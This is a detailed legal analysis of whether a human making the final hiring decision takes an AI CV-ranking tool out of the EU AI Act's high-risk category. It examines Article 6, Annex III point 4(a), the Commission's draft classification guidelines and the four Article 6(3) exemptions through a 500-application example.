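# Does a human final decision take an AI ranking tool out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category?

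## The claim, the law and the example used throughout

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans nine practices. Companies may sell and use "high-risk" systems, a much larger group, but only if they meet a long set of requirements. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" among the high-risk uses.

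Under the text of the AI Act, a human final decision does not by itself take a tool that ranks or recommends people out of the high-risk category, though vendors and employers sometimes argue that it does for their own product. The European Commission takes the same view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), where it writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose intended purpose appears on the Act's list of high-risk uses. What the human does can still matter at a later step, because the Act exempts some minor tasks and human involvement can help a vendor show that the tool's own task is minor, for instance that it only prepares files for someone else to assess. But the Commission adds that a vendor cannot make a system exempt "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

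### The final-decision argument

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. *The tool only ranks, scores or recommends people.* As a description this is often true. Its legal weight depends on the use the vendor intends for the ranking, which is the subject of the next section.
2. *A person makes the final decision.* The next section also asks whether this changes the tool's intended purpose. The section on human overseers takes up the factual side: how often reviewers correct the advice they get.
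3. *The Act exempts AI systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.* The section on the four exemptions tests this one.
4. *So the tool is exempt, and not high-risk.* Even if everything above holds, this conclusion has to survive a separate rule that a listed system which profiles people is always high-risk.

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument describe who does what, while step 3 is about influence. Connecting them requires an unstated premise, that a ranking has no material influence on the outcome as long as a person makes the final decision. This is a claim about how people use ranked lists, and it isn't obviously true. A recruiter can make every decision personally and still make most of them because of where a name appeared on the list.

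The argument has some basis in the law. Article 6(3), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, takes a listed system out of the high-risk category where it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The law firm Ropes & Gray gave employers a careful, softer version of the argument before the draft guidelines came out. It said that a tool which only assists a human reviewer may still be high-risk, but that the analysis often depends on material influence and on whether the oversight is genuine. Ewpire's *HR Screener High-Risk Deployment Annex*, a small vendor's contract document still in preparation, contains a blunter version. It applies the high-risk label to systems that "take or materially determine" a hire, a condition that the Act's entry on recruitment does not contain. After the draft guidelines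 appeared, DLA Piper told employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that tools which materially influence employment decisions may be high-risk "even if a human makes the final decision".

Software that infers a recommendation from its input can be an AI system under the Act, just as software that decides can. The definition in Article 3(1) includes "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as outputs, so a vendor can't exclude a tool from the definition merely because it only makes recommendations.

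### Providers, deployers and the two routes into the category

The Act divides responsibility between two main roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. When an employer buys recruitment software, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

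The difference matters because the provider must determine whether its system is high-risk before it sells the first licence. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators who police products on sale, supervise that judgment. So an employer that says "our recruiters always decide" is using its own practice to answer a question that the law requires the provider to answer. An employer can take on the provider's role, though. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25(1), this happens when a company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants could be in this position.

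Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety legislation in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Article 6(2) covers particular uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Tools that rank job applicants fall under Article 6(2), and the exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to that route.

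A system used in one of the eight areas is high-risk only if its specific use is on the list, which is exhaustive unless the Commission amends it. The entry for hiring, point 4(a) of Annex III, covers AI systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons" (human beings, not companies). It names three uses in particular: placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering job applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(a) does not mention who takes the hiring decision.

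Employers and providers have a reason to argue that a tool is not high-risk, because high-risk status brings costly duties. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers usable instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it adequately accurate and robust. Ropes & Gray list the deployer's duties as following the provider's instructions, assigning oversight to competent people, monitoring the system, keeping its logs and, where the law requires it, informing workers' representatives before the tool goes live. Both sets of duties include human oversight, so an employer who points out that a recruiter reads the results is describing something the Act already requires for high-risk systems.

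### Five hundred CVs

An employer advertises a job and receives 500 applications. It has bought a tool that scores each CV against the job description and lists the applicants from highest to lowest score. A recruiter reads the top 50 CVs and invites 10 people to interview. The tool does not reject anyone. The recruiter is free to open any of the other 450 files or ignore the list, but usually does neither.

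Ropes & Gray use a starker case, in which a tool cuts 500 CVs to a shortlist of 10 overnight and a hiring manager glances at the list and invites all 10. The final-decision argument is stronger for the recruiter with 50 files, who reads them and turns down four out of every five candidates the tool put forward. If the argument fails for this recruiter, it also fails for the manager.

Even so, the claim that a person decides is accurate for only 50 of the 500 applicants. The recruiter read those 50 applications, chose 10 people and turned down 40. The other 450 were not chosen either, and nobody opened their CVs.

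The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a very similar example, a job-matching tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, labels such as "high fit" and rankings such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations". The Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because its rankings and scores are a primary input for the decision.

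### When the rules apply

No recruitment vendor has to meet these requirements yet, although data protection law already applies to what its tool does. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products, which Article 6(1) covers, start on 2 August 2028. The postponement applies to the classification rule in Article 6 as well as the duties that depend on it. Guidance written before the summer of 2026, including the piece by Ropes & Gray, often gives the old date.

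Secondary sources disagree about when the Omnibus became law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service updated in October 2026, says that the Council and Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 29 May 2026. The dates to use are those in the Official Journal, where EU law appears in its authentic form. It dates Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

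The legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The same European Parliament timeline supports their point about standards. It shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a provider that has lawfully put a system on the market before the new starting date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor of CV software may ship updates every few weeks, so its obligations will depend heavily on which updates count as significant. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026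 as the cut-off for existing systems, but the amended article has replaced that date.

### What weight the draft guidelines carry

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with a list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a spokesperson attributed the delay to the Commission's wish to include as much feedback as possible. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and opened a consultation until 23 June. It later extended the consultation to 23 July, the closing date shown on its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

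The final text should be adopted by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. No final version appears to be out as of early December. Anyone with a real tool to classify should check for one first and, if it exists, use its wording and paragraph numbers. The draft is unfinished in places. One of the Commission's recruitment examples exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database because this is a "narrow procedural task", but it cites point (d) of Article 6(3), which covers preparatory tasks.

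The guidelines will not be binding even after they are adopted. The European Commission states in paragraph 6 that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Article 6 does not yet apply, so a ruling may be years away. Until then, the guidelines will probably settle most cases in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow them, and Secure Privacy advises any provider that departs from them to keep its reasons on file.

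The answer to the final-decision argument rests partly on the wording of point 4(a), the conditions for exemption and the profiling rule, which are law and will stand whatever the Commission does with its draft. It also rests on the Commission's reading that human involvement has no effect on classification under Article 6(2). That reading fits the text well, but the Commission could still soften it before adoption, and a court could disagree with it afterwards.

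## Whether a human decision-maker changes what the tool is intended for

Article 6(2), as given on the European Commission's page, provides in a single sentence that "AI systems referred to in Annex III shall be considered to be high-risk". It sets no condition about who takes the decision. The first legal step for the CV-ranking tool is therefore to compare the use the vendor describes with the wording of point 4(a). That entry, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the words "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", and a vendor's description of the tool would probably use some of them.

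The European Commission notes in paragraph 78 of the draft guidelines that the vendor has to make this comparison before anyone uses the tool. This is a problem for the final-decision argument, which relies on how customers' recruiters behave later, when they use it. The same software may go to one employer whose recruiter studies 50 files and to another whose manager invites everyone at the top of the list. The Act attaches high-risk status to the system, so the status can't vary with how carefully each customer reviews candidates.

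### Paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission says in paragraph 70 that human involvement has no effect on classification, but that paragraph is about whether a system is on the list. Intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of that, and human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which people are meant to use it. Paragraph 71 is about the exemptions in Article 6(3). There, the "type and degree of human involvement" may count, but only as evidence that the tool itself performs a narrow procedural task, prepares an assessment, or improves work a person has already finished.

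Human involvement can be irrelevant in one paragraph and relevant in the next because a tool can have a listed purpose and still perform only a minor task within it. Suppose an employer's software files 500 CVs in a searchable database, and a recruiter then searches it and reads what she finds. The vendor can point to her work as evidence that the assessment happens after the software has finished. If she uses a ranking tool instead, the tool has scored the applicants before she opens any files, so it has done more than filing, however carefully she reads afterwards.

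Paragraph 70 is more open to objection because Article 3(12), which the European Commission quotes in its general principles, defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use". A vendor's instructions could require a recruiter to read every application before rejecting anyone. That requirement would then be part of the intended purpose, so the claim that human involvement can never change that purpose seems too strong. The Commission relies on the context and conditions of use in paragraph 71, so it appears to use a broader notion of purpose there than in paragraph 70.

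A human final decision makes little difference for recruitment tools. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers tools intended for use in selecting people, and ranking applicants is such a use even if a recruiter must read every file. The objection that a human decides is stronger where the Annex III entry refers to making decisions, as point 4(b) does for existing staff.

Paragraph 71 also leaves out tools that detect patterns in past decisions, although the exemption for them, Article 6(3)(c), is the only one of the four whose text mentions "proper human review". This omission doesn't affect a tool that ranks new applicants, but the Commission should correct it in the final version.

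### Why a disclaimer does not settle the purpose

If the purpose depends on what the vendor specifies, a vendor might try to avoid the high-risk category by adding a clause that the tool only supports decisions and the customer makes every final one. This clause doesn't exclude any of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. If anything, it confirms that customers will use the output to choose among applicants.

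A clause that forbids use in recruitment does address what the tool is intended for, but it fails if the vendor's other material contradicts it. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose comes from the instructions for use, the promotional or sales materials, the vendor's statements and the technical documentation, so a vendor can't rely only on the document that suits it. The European Commission states in paragraph 12 that "merely asserting" an exclusion, for example in the terms of service, is insufficient where the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes the excluded use. It requires limits on use to be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". A company that advertises candidate ranking on its website but prohibits candidate selection in its terms of service does not meet that standard.

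Paragraph 12 goes further for products with many uses, such as general-purpose chatbots. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This part is easier to contest, because the Act has a separate concept for foreseeable use outside the intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13), and the Commission says in paragraph 10 that this must be kept apart from intended purpose.

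DLA Piper (2026) takes a different view of such products, arguing that the user of a tool like Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use, therefore defines its intended purpose, and may take on the provider's obligations as a result. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use the *provider* intends, but it fits Article 25(1), which covers companies that change a system's purpose. The dispute doesn't affect the vendor of a dedicated CV-ranking tool, because the vendor sells the tool for recruitment.

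### How much influence point 4(a) requires

The European Commission reads point 4(a) broadly, as covering activities that "relate to or impact the substance of the recruitment process" (paragraph 245). These include prospecting and screening before anyone applies, as well as shortlisting, grading, ranking and testing. The Commission treats the uses named in point 4(a) as examples, so a recruitment tool can fall under the point without matching any of them (paragraph 250). It takes this broad view because recruitment is the main way into the labour market and employers have more power and information than applicants (paragraph 244).

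The phrase "analyse and filter" can cover a tool that analyses applications but removes none of them. In paragraph 253, the Commission says that a tool need not perform both functions, and that "analysis that influences access to later stages operates de facto as filtering". The tool in the example lists all 500 applicants and rejects nobody, but the recruiter reads only the first 50, so an applicant ranked 430th is in effect filtered out. The Commission contrasts this with purely descriptive analysis, such as converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories.

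Paragraph 254 is more directly relevant to the final-decision argument. The Commission reads "evaluate candidates" as covering any assessment of their suitability, merit or potential, including by score or ranking. The evaluation need not directly determine who gets the job. "It suffices that it appreciably influences the decision-making process", for instance by drawing up shortlists or prioritising certain applicants. If that is right, the condition in Ewpire's contract document, that a system must take or materially determine the hiring decision, is far too strict.

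The word "appreciably" is not in point 4(a) and probably echoes the Act's preamble. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, employment systems should be high-risk because they "may have an appreciable impact on future career prospects". But a recital of this kind explains why the legislators listed a whole group of uses, and it doesn't obviously set a threshold that each tool has to reach.

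Turning influence into a threshold also lets a vendor argue that its recruiters are so independent that the ranking has no appreciable influence on them. That would bring human involvement back into the step from which paragraph 70 excludes it. The draft doesn't address this argument. The reading that best fits paragraph 70 is that what counts is the influence the vendor intends the output to have. On that reading the argument fails, because the purpose of ranking applicants is to affect whom a recruiter looks at first.

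The draft is also unclear about where purely factual tools belong. Software that displays an unaltered employment history "may fall outside scope", according to paragraph 254, while the degree-sorting software in paragraph 253 may qualify for an exemption, which implies that it is within scope. A tool that scores people fits neither description. Whether a factual tool is exempt or outside scope matters because only a vendor that relies on an exemption has to document its assessment.

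### Provisions that assume a person decides

So far much of this depends on a non-binding draft. Other articles of the Act support the same conclusion, and they are law.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14* page. If the power to override took a system out of the high-risk category, complying with Article 14 would exempt a provider from it, which can't be what the legislators meant. This argument is weaker than it first looks, because a defender of the ranking tool can answer that Article 14 is aimed at systems that act by themselves while someone watches and can stop them. On this view, Article 14 would still apply to plenty of systems even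 if tools whose users decide each case were not high-risk.

Article 14(5) is stronger evidence that a human decision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. With certain exceptions, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law requires this human review and still classes the system as high-risk. Similarly, under Article 26(10), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who run such searches after the event may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output", and the systems they use are also high-risk.

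Article 26(11), which bears more directly on recruitment, requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to an Annex III high-risk system that makes decisions about them or is used to "assist in making decisions". A system that assists leaves the decision to a person, so the reference to assistance would cover nothing if a human decision were enough to end high-risk status.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly and adversely affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, describes the right somewhat more narrowly, as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word that the article does not contain. In both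 versions, the deployer makes the decision using the system's output.

Article 86 is imperfect evidence, though, because a deployer is usually a company, and a company that lets its software send out rejections automatically has also, in law, taken those decisions. The article is therefore compatible with a human decision-maker but doesn't strictly require one. Better evidence of a human decision-maker is that the explanation must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", which suggests that the procedure has other participants.

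Articles 14(5) and 26(11) show that a human decision doesn't always end a tool's high-risk status. They don't rule out the narrower claim that some assisting tools are exempt because they have so little influence. These provisions apply only to systems that remain high-risk after the exemptions in Article 6(3), so they can't show which tools those exemptions cover.

### "To make decisions": the reply from point 4(b)

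The best textual reply comes from point 4(b), the next entry on the list, which covers people who already have the job. It refers to AI systems used "to make decisions" about the terms of their work, their promotion and their dismissal. Point 8(a), on the courts, refers instead to systems that "assist a judicial authority", a phrase the European Commission repeats in its examples. According to this reply, the drafters described assistance where they meant to include it, so "make decisions" covers only tools that decide. Software that recommends three employees to a manager for promotion would therefore not be on the list.

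Other parts of the Act lend this some support. The definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" and "decisions" as separate outputs. Article 26(11), cited above against the vendor, also distinguishes between making decisions and assisting in them.

But the reply doesn't help the vendor of the CV-ranking tool, because point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection and doesn't contain the words "make decisions". If the drafters chose their verbs carefully, the wording of point 4(a) counts against the vendor. Point 8(a) also gives little support to the view that a human decision-maker prevents high-risk status, since the tools it lists only help judges, who decide the cases. In one of its examples, the European Commission refuses an exemption to a system that drafts decisions in small claims, because of the system's "proximity to the decision-making and impact on the decision".

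The reply is serious for tools that employers use on existing staff. The European Commission answers it in paragraph 258 by reading "decisions" functionally, so that the phrase also covers systems whose user signs off the decision but "significantly relies" on the software's output. The Commission's employment page applies this approach to a ride-hailing platform whose software sets drivers' pay. Human oversight exists formally, but in practice the algorithm alone determines pay and appeals rarely change the result.

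This makes sense as policy, because otherwise an employer could avoid point 4(b) by having a manager sign whatever the software produced. But it fits badly with paragraph 70. If a system is on the list because managers rely on it, then what the human does affects classification under Article 6(2). The Commission could say that it means the degree of reliance the provider designed the tool for, which would bring the question back to intended purpose. But the ride-hailing example doesn't read that way, because it describes what happens "in practice". A provider of promotion software that wanted to contest its classification in court would probably begin with this inconsistency.

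Even if that argument succeeded, the tool might still be high-risk. Point 4(b) also covers systems that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and systems that "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Neither phrase refers to decisions. Software that ranks employees for promotion from their performance records would probably count as evaluating performance, even if a human decides whom to promote.

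### Legal commentary before and after May 2026

Before the draft appeared, lawyers had only the Act's text to interpret, and their advice varied. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* addressed a question the firm often heard from clients, which was whether HR tools, including ones that draft job adverts and annual reviews, are high-risk when employers use them in connection with hiring and firing. The firm wrote that the answer was generally "no", but that it is not always so clear-cut. Lewis Silkin, in *AI recruitment*, expected the employment category to be "fairly all pervasive". It considered the scope of the exemption uncertain and hoped that guidance would clarify it. The two firms may disagree less than it seems, since drafting a job advert is a very different task from ranking applicants.

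In older advice, the practical test was often whether the manager rubber-stamps the output. The Ropes & Gray manager who invites all 10 people on an overnight shortlist would fail that test, while the recruiter who reads 50 CVs and turns down 40 would pass. The test suits lawyers advising employers, because employers can control how their managers work. It is much less useful to a vendor that has to classify its product before any manager has seen it.

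Commentary on the draft tends to start from the system's intended purpose instead. Freshfields explains that human oversight does not alter that purpose, and calls the treatment of human involvement one of the most significant clarifications in the guidelines. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* has the heading "Human involvement does not remove high-risk status". Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026) makes the slightly milder claim that human involvement does not "automatically" exclude that status.

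DLA Piper, by contrast, identifies material influence on employment decisions as the key issue. This is closer to the old question of whether a human merely rubber-stamps the tool's output than to paragraph 70. It is still a fair reading of the Commission's examples, because in several of them the Commission mentions the tool's effect on selection when placing it under point 4(a).

These firms' agreement adds little independent support for the Commission's view, because they are all describing the same draft. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* notes that Article 6 itself "hasn't changed" from the law the firms were advising on before May, but vendors now have a much better idea of how a regulator is likely to read it. A vendor that still wants to rely on its customers' careful recruiters will have to do so under Article 6(3),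 where influence on the outcome is part of the legal text.

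## The four exemptions and the test of material influence

Article 6(3) is the vendor's only way to keep a listed tool out of the high-risk category. Its phrase "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" is the legal basis for the final-decision argument. The Commission's first proposal had no exemption, and the Council and Parliament each wrote one that differs considerably from the final text.

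### How the exemption arose

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document from September 2023, sets the three institutions' versions side by side. In the Commission's version, from April 2021, every AI system referred to in Annex III was high-risk, so a vendor could have contested that classification only by arguing that its tool was not on the list.

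The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed its position in December 2022. Under that position, a listed system would be high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision to be taken" and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The Council's recital said output could be accessory if it had only negligible or minor relevance to what a person did, as when AI was used to translate text for information or to manage documents. The Commission would have a year from the law's entry into force to specify when output was purely accessory, in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The business federation BusinessEurope complained that leaving such a crucial question to a later act would give investors no certainty in the short term.

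Parliament's position of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers were to consider how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm might be, and whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. A provider that saw no significant risk had to notify a national authority, which then had three months to object. Providers that misclassified a system and sold it before that deadline risked a fine.

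The final-decision argument would have been strongest under Parliament's text, because its test was open-ended. A vendor could have argued that a recruiter who catches the tool's mistakes makes harm less probable, and probability was one of the things Parliament wanted providers to consider. The vendor would still have had to persuade a regulator, and the Commission was due to publish guidelines on which outputs were risky, which might have ruled out the argument before it reached one. The Council's text left less room. A vendor could easily call a recommendation accessory to the recruiter's choice, but under the Council's recital an output was accessory only if it had almost no relevance to the decision, and profiling typically didn't qualify.

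Parliament also gave human control a role in its version of Article 7, which covers how the Commission may change Annex III. The factors to consider included "the extent of human oversight" and the possibility of overriding recommendations. Here Parliament accepted that human control can lower risk, but it used the point to decide which uses belong on the list, not whether to exempt one vendor's product.

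The Council presidency's compromise draft of September 2023 was close to the final law. It made listed systems high-risk by default and allowed exceptions for narrow procedural tasks of low complexity, for tasks that confirm or improve an accessory factor in a human assessment, and for preparatory tasks. The condition on decision patterns came later. The exception for accessory factors would have suited the vendor of a ranking tool better than anything in the final text, because the software could have worked alongside an assessment that was still under way. The corresponding exception in the final text only covers software that improves something a person has already finished.

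Negotiators failed to agree on this compromise on 2 and 3 October, according to a follow-up note from the Council of the European Union. The exemption had meanwhile drawn legal criticism inside Parliament. *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) records a request for an opinion by Parliament's legal office that a news report had mentioned. Parliament replied that its Legal Service had written no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper" dated 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III. Leading members of Parliament kept the exemption despite the legal concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, and by then the criteria covered systems with minimal influence on the outcome of decisions. Negotiators had agreed on wording for Article 6 by 26 October, according to *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with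 Questions Remaining* (2023) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

In BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), published on 7 September, 118 civil society organisations objected, more basically, that a company subject to the law would itself decide whether the law applied to it. An endnote in Amnesty International's copy (2023) shows that they meant both the Council's and Parliament's versions. They predicted that unscrupulous developers would avoid the basic requirements and put responsible ones at a disadvantage, and they asked legislators to return to the Commission's original Article 6 (Access Now, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*). A second letter from that month, Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*, adds that public authorities would also be able to exempt themselves.

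The final text partly answers this objection. A provider can no longer rely on its own general view of the risk, because it has to fit the tool into a short list of tasks. But the provider still makes the first assessment, and it doesn't have to send a regulator the reasoned notification that Parliament had proposed.

### What counts as material influence

The phrase about material influence is in the first subparagraph of Article 6(3). Under the second subparagraph, the exemption applies if the system meets any of four conditions, lettered (a) to (d). The third subparagraph, covered in the next section, withdraws the exemption from any system that profiles people.

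Recital 53, which the European Commission quotes in paragraph 105 of the draft guidelines, explains what material influence means. A system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance of a decision and, through that, the result. The recital applies this test to all decisions, "whether human or automated".

The final-decision argument depends on the recruiter's decision breaking the link between the ranking and the outcome. The recital's words "whether human or automated" are a serious problem for that argument because they imply that software can influence a human decision. If the ranking changes which ten people the recruiter invites, it has influenced the outcome, even though she chose every one of them.

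Article 6(3) itself refers to "decision making" without limiting the phrase to automated decisions. Two of its four conditions also describe software that works on something a person has already done, which would make little sense if the exemption concerned only decisions made without human involvement. The case for including human decisions therefore doesn't depend only on the recital's phrase "whether human or automated", which a vendor might say isn't binding because a recital can explain an article but can't change it.

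The recital's definition also sets no minimum size of effect, although the word "materially" suggests one. Taken literally, it covers any effect on the substance of a decision that carries through to the outcome. That reading is probably too strict, because the same recital requires only that the possible impact of preparatory tasks be "very low". But the definition still makes it hard for a vendor to argue that its tool changes too few outcomes to count.

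The draft guidelines contain a slip in paragraph 85, where the Commission writes that exempt systems typically don't influence the outcome of decision-making "by the system". Those three words would restrict the test to automated decisions, which is all a vendor would need to argue that a human final decision exempts its tool. They contradict the recital that the paragraph summarises, and the Commission uses the correct wording 20 paragraphs later.

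### Narrow procedural tasks

Condition (a) covers a system that its provider intends "to perform a narrow procedural task". Recital 53 gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission says in paragraph 92 that the condition covers software that categorises data or changes its format, structure or presentation. One of its examples is a system that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for. The grade is on the form, and the system doesn't assess whether the child would be a good pupil.

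Paragraph 93 excludes from exemption software that makes "a value judgement of data relevant for decision-making", because the Commission considers that such software has a broader impact on the assessment that follows. Its examples are labelling material as useful or less useful and "attributing a score or ranking to input data".

The CV tool does both, so it clearly falls within this exclusion. It sorts CVs by a score, and that score is a judgement about which CVs fit the job better. The sorting is therefore more than mechanical, though a vendor might argue that only the recruiter does the judging. The school system needs no comparable judgement, because it only reads which grade the parents wrote down.

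The words "score or ranking" are too broad, since they would also cover a list of applications in order of arrival. The Commission is more careful in an example about visa files, where software that scans documents, files them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates can be exempt as long as it doesn't rank "in a manner that evaluates", hide documents or suggest next steps. The CV tool isn't exempt under this better version of the rule either.

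### Finished human work and past decisions

Condition (b) covers a system intended "to improve the result of a previously completed human activity". The European Commission divides this into three elements in paragraph 94: a person has completed an activity, the activity led to a result, and the system improves that result. The CV tool does not meet the first element because it scores the applicants before the recruiter has looked at any of them.

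Suppose the employer reversed the order, so that the recruiter read all 500 CVs and picked ten people before running the tool, which then proposed replacing three of them. She would have completed an activity with a result. But according to paragraph 96, improving a result means refining or verifying it, and the software must not be intended to produce a materially different one. Nor should the improvement change the "legal or economic position" of the people concerned, as it would if three people lost their interviews to three others. A tool that only pointed out that she had misread a date or contradicted her own notes would have a much better claim to the exemption.

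In one education example, the Commission applies condition (b) more broadly than its own definition allows. A person supervising an online exam notices a student behaving suspiciously and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's behaviour and reports that it is consistent with cheating, and the supervisor decides what to do next. The Commission exempts this system. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 96, because a suspicion is hardly a finished piece of work, and a report supporting an accusation of cheating can change the student's position.

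A vendor seeking support in the draft has good reason to cite this example, since the system gives a specific evaluation of a person and is still exempt. But the example doesn't cover the CV tool. The supervisor forms a view of one student before using the software, whereas the recruiter uses the software to find out which applicants to assess.

Condition (c) covers software that looks for patterns in past decisions or departures from them. Recital 53 gives the example of a system that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies. The Commission accepts in paragraph 99 that this software may have a more substantive role than the other conditions allow, because its findings can lead somebody to revise a finished assessment. In return, it sets three limits: the human assessment must be complete, the software may only compare it with earlier decisions, and nobody may change the assessment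 because of the software's findings without "proper human review". The Commission explains this as a meaningful and comprehensive review that also takes account of what the first assessor considered.

Condition (c) is the only part of Article 6(3) where a human review after the software has run helps the provider. That review is a second human look at a case that a person has already assessed, so the condition does not cover a recruiter who reads the top 50 CVs in a ranking and is the first person to assess them.

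A ranking tool trained on an employer's previous hires detects patterns in past decisions, but it does not meet condition (c) if it uses those patterns to score new applicants. The Commission says in paragraph 101 that the software "must not infer relevant criteria from previous decisions" and use them to propose a new assessment.

### Preparatory tasks and the 450 unread applications

The vendor's best hope is condition (d), which covers a system intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to one of the listed uses. The vendor can say that the recruiter assesses the applicants and the ranking only helps her prepare. The ranking does come first, and she does make her own assessment afterwards.

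The European Commission describes preparatory tasks as ones that occur before the actual assessment (paragraph 104), but timing alone is not enough. The examples in recital 53 are indexing, searching, processing and linking, and the Commission explains in paragraph 106 that these add structure to the material for a later assessment without providing an assessment themselves. The Commission's test in paragraph 107 is the task's role in the decision-making process and its closeness to "the final human decision". Because this test measures closeness to a human decision, the Commission evidently expects a person to decide at the end.

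Under paragraph 108, output that informs a person's assessment can be preparatory only if it is a "general input or factor", such as supplementary information. In the Commission's example, software gives an official handling benefit claims the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but doesn't analyse the claim. The Commission says that software intended to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" plays a decisive role and so can't be preparatory. The CV tool scores each applicant's fit with the job, which is an evaluation of the case.

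The Commission has arguably turned a factual question, whether a recommendation is decisive, into a definition. Some recommendations aren't decisive, because people ignore them. If a recruiter read all 500 CVs carefully and overruled the tool half the time, few people would call its role decisive. Condition (d) mentions only a preparatory task, so a court might not adopt the Commission's reasoning. It could reach the same result more simply by holding that a suitability score is already an assessment and so can't be preparation for one.

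The running example also has a problem that doesn't depend on paragraph 108. A task can prepare an assessment only if an assessment follows. For most of the applicants none does:

| | Applicants | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter opens the CV and invites the applicant | 10 | 2% |
| Recruiter opens the CV and turns the applicant down | 40 | 8% |
| Nobody opens the CV | 450 | 90% |

The employer rejects 490 people, and no human has read the applications of 450 of them, more than nine in ten. Even if the recruiter signs all 490 rejection letters herself, she has still assessed only 40 of those applicants. The tool's score was the only assessment of the other 450.

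The ranking changes each applicant's chances of an interview, even if the recruiter judges the files independently. If she had no tool, opened 50 files at random and invited ten people, each applicant would have a 2% chance. With the tool, an applicant in the top 50 has an average chance of 20%, and an applicant in 51st place has none. She could disagree with the tool about every name in the top 50 and still choose all ten people from that group.

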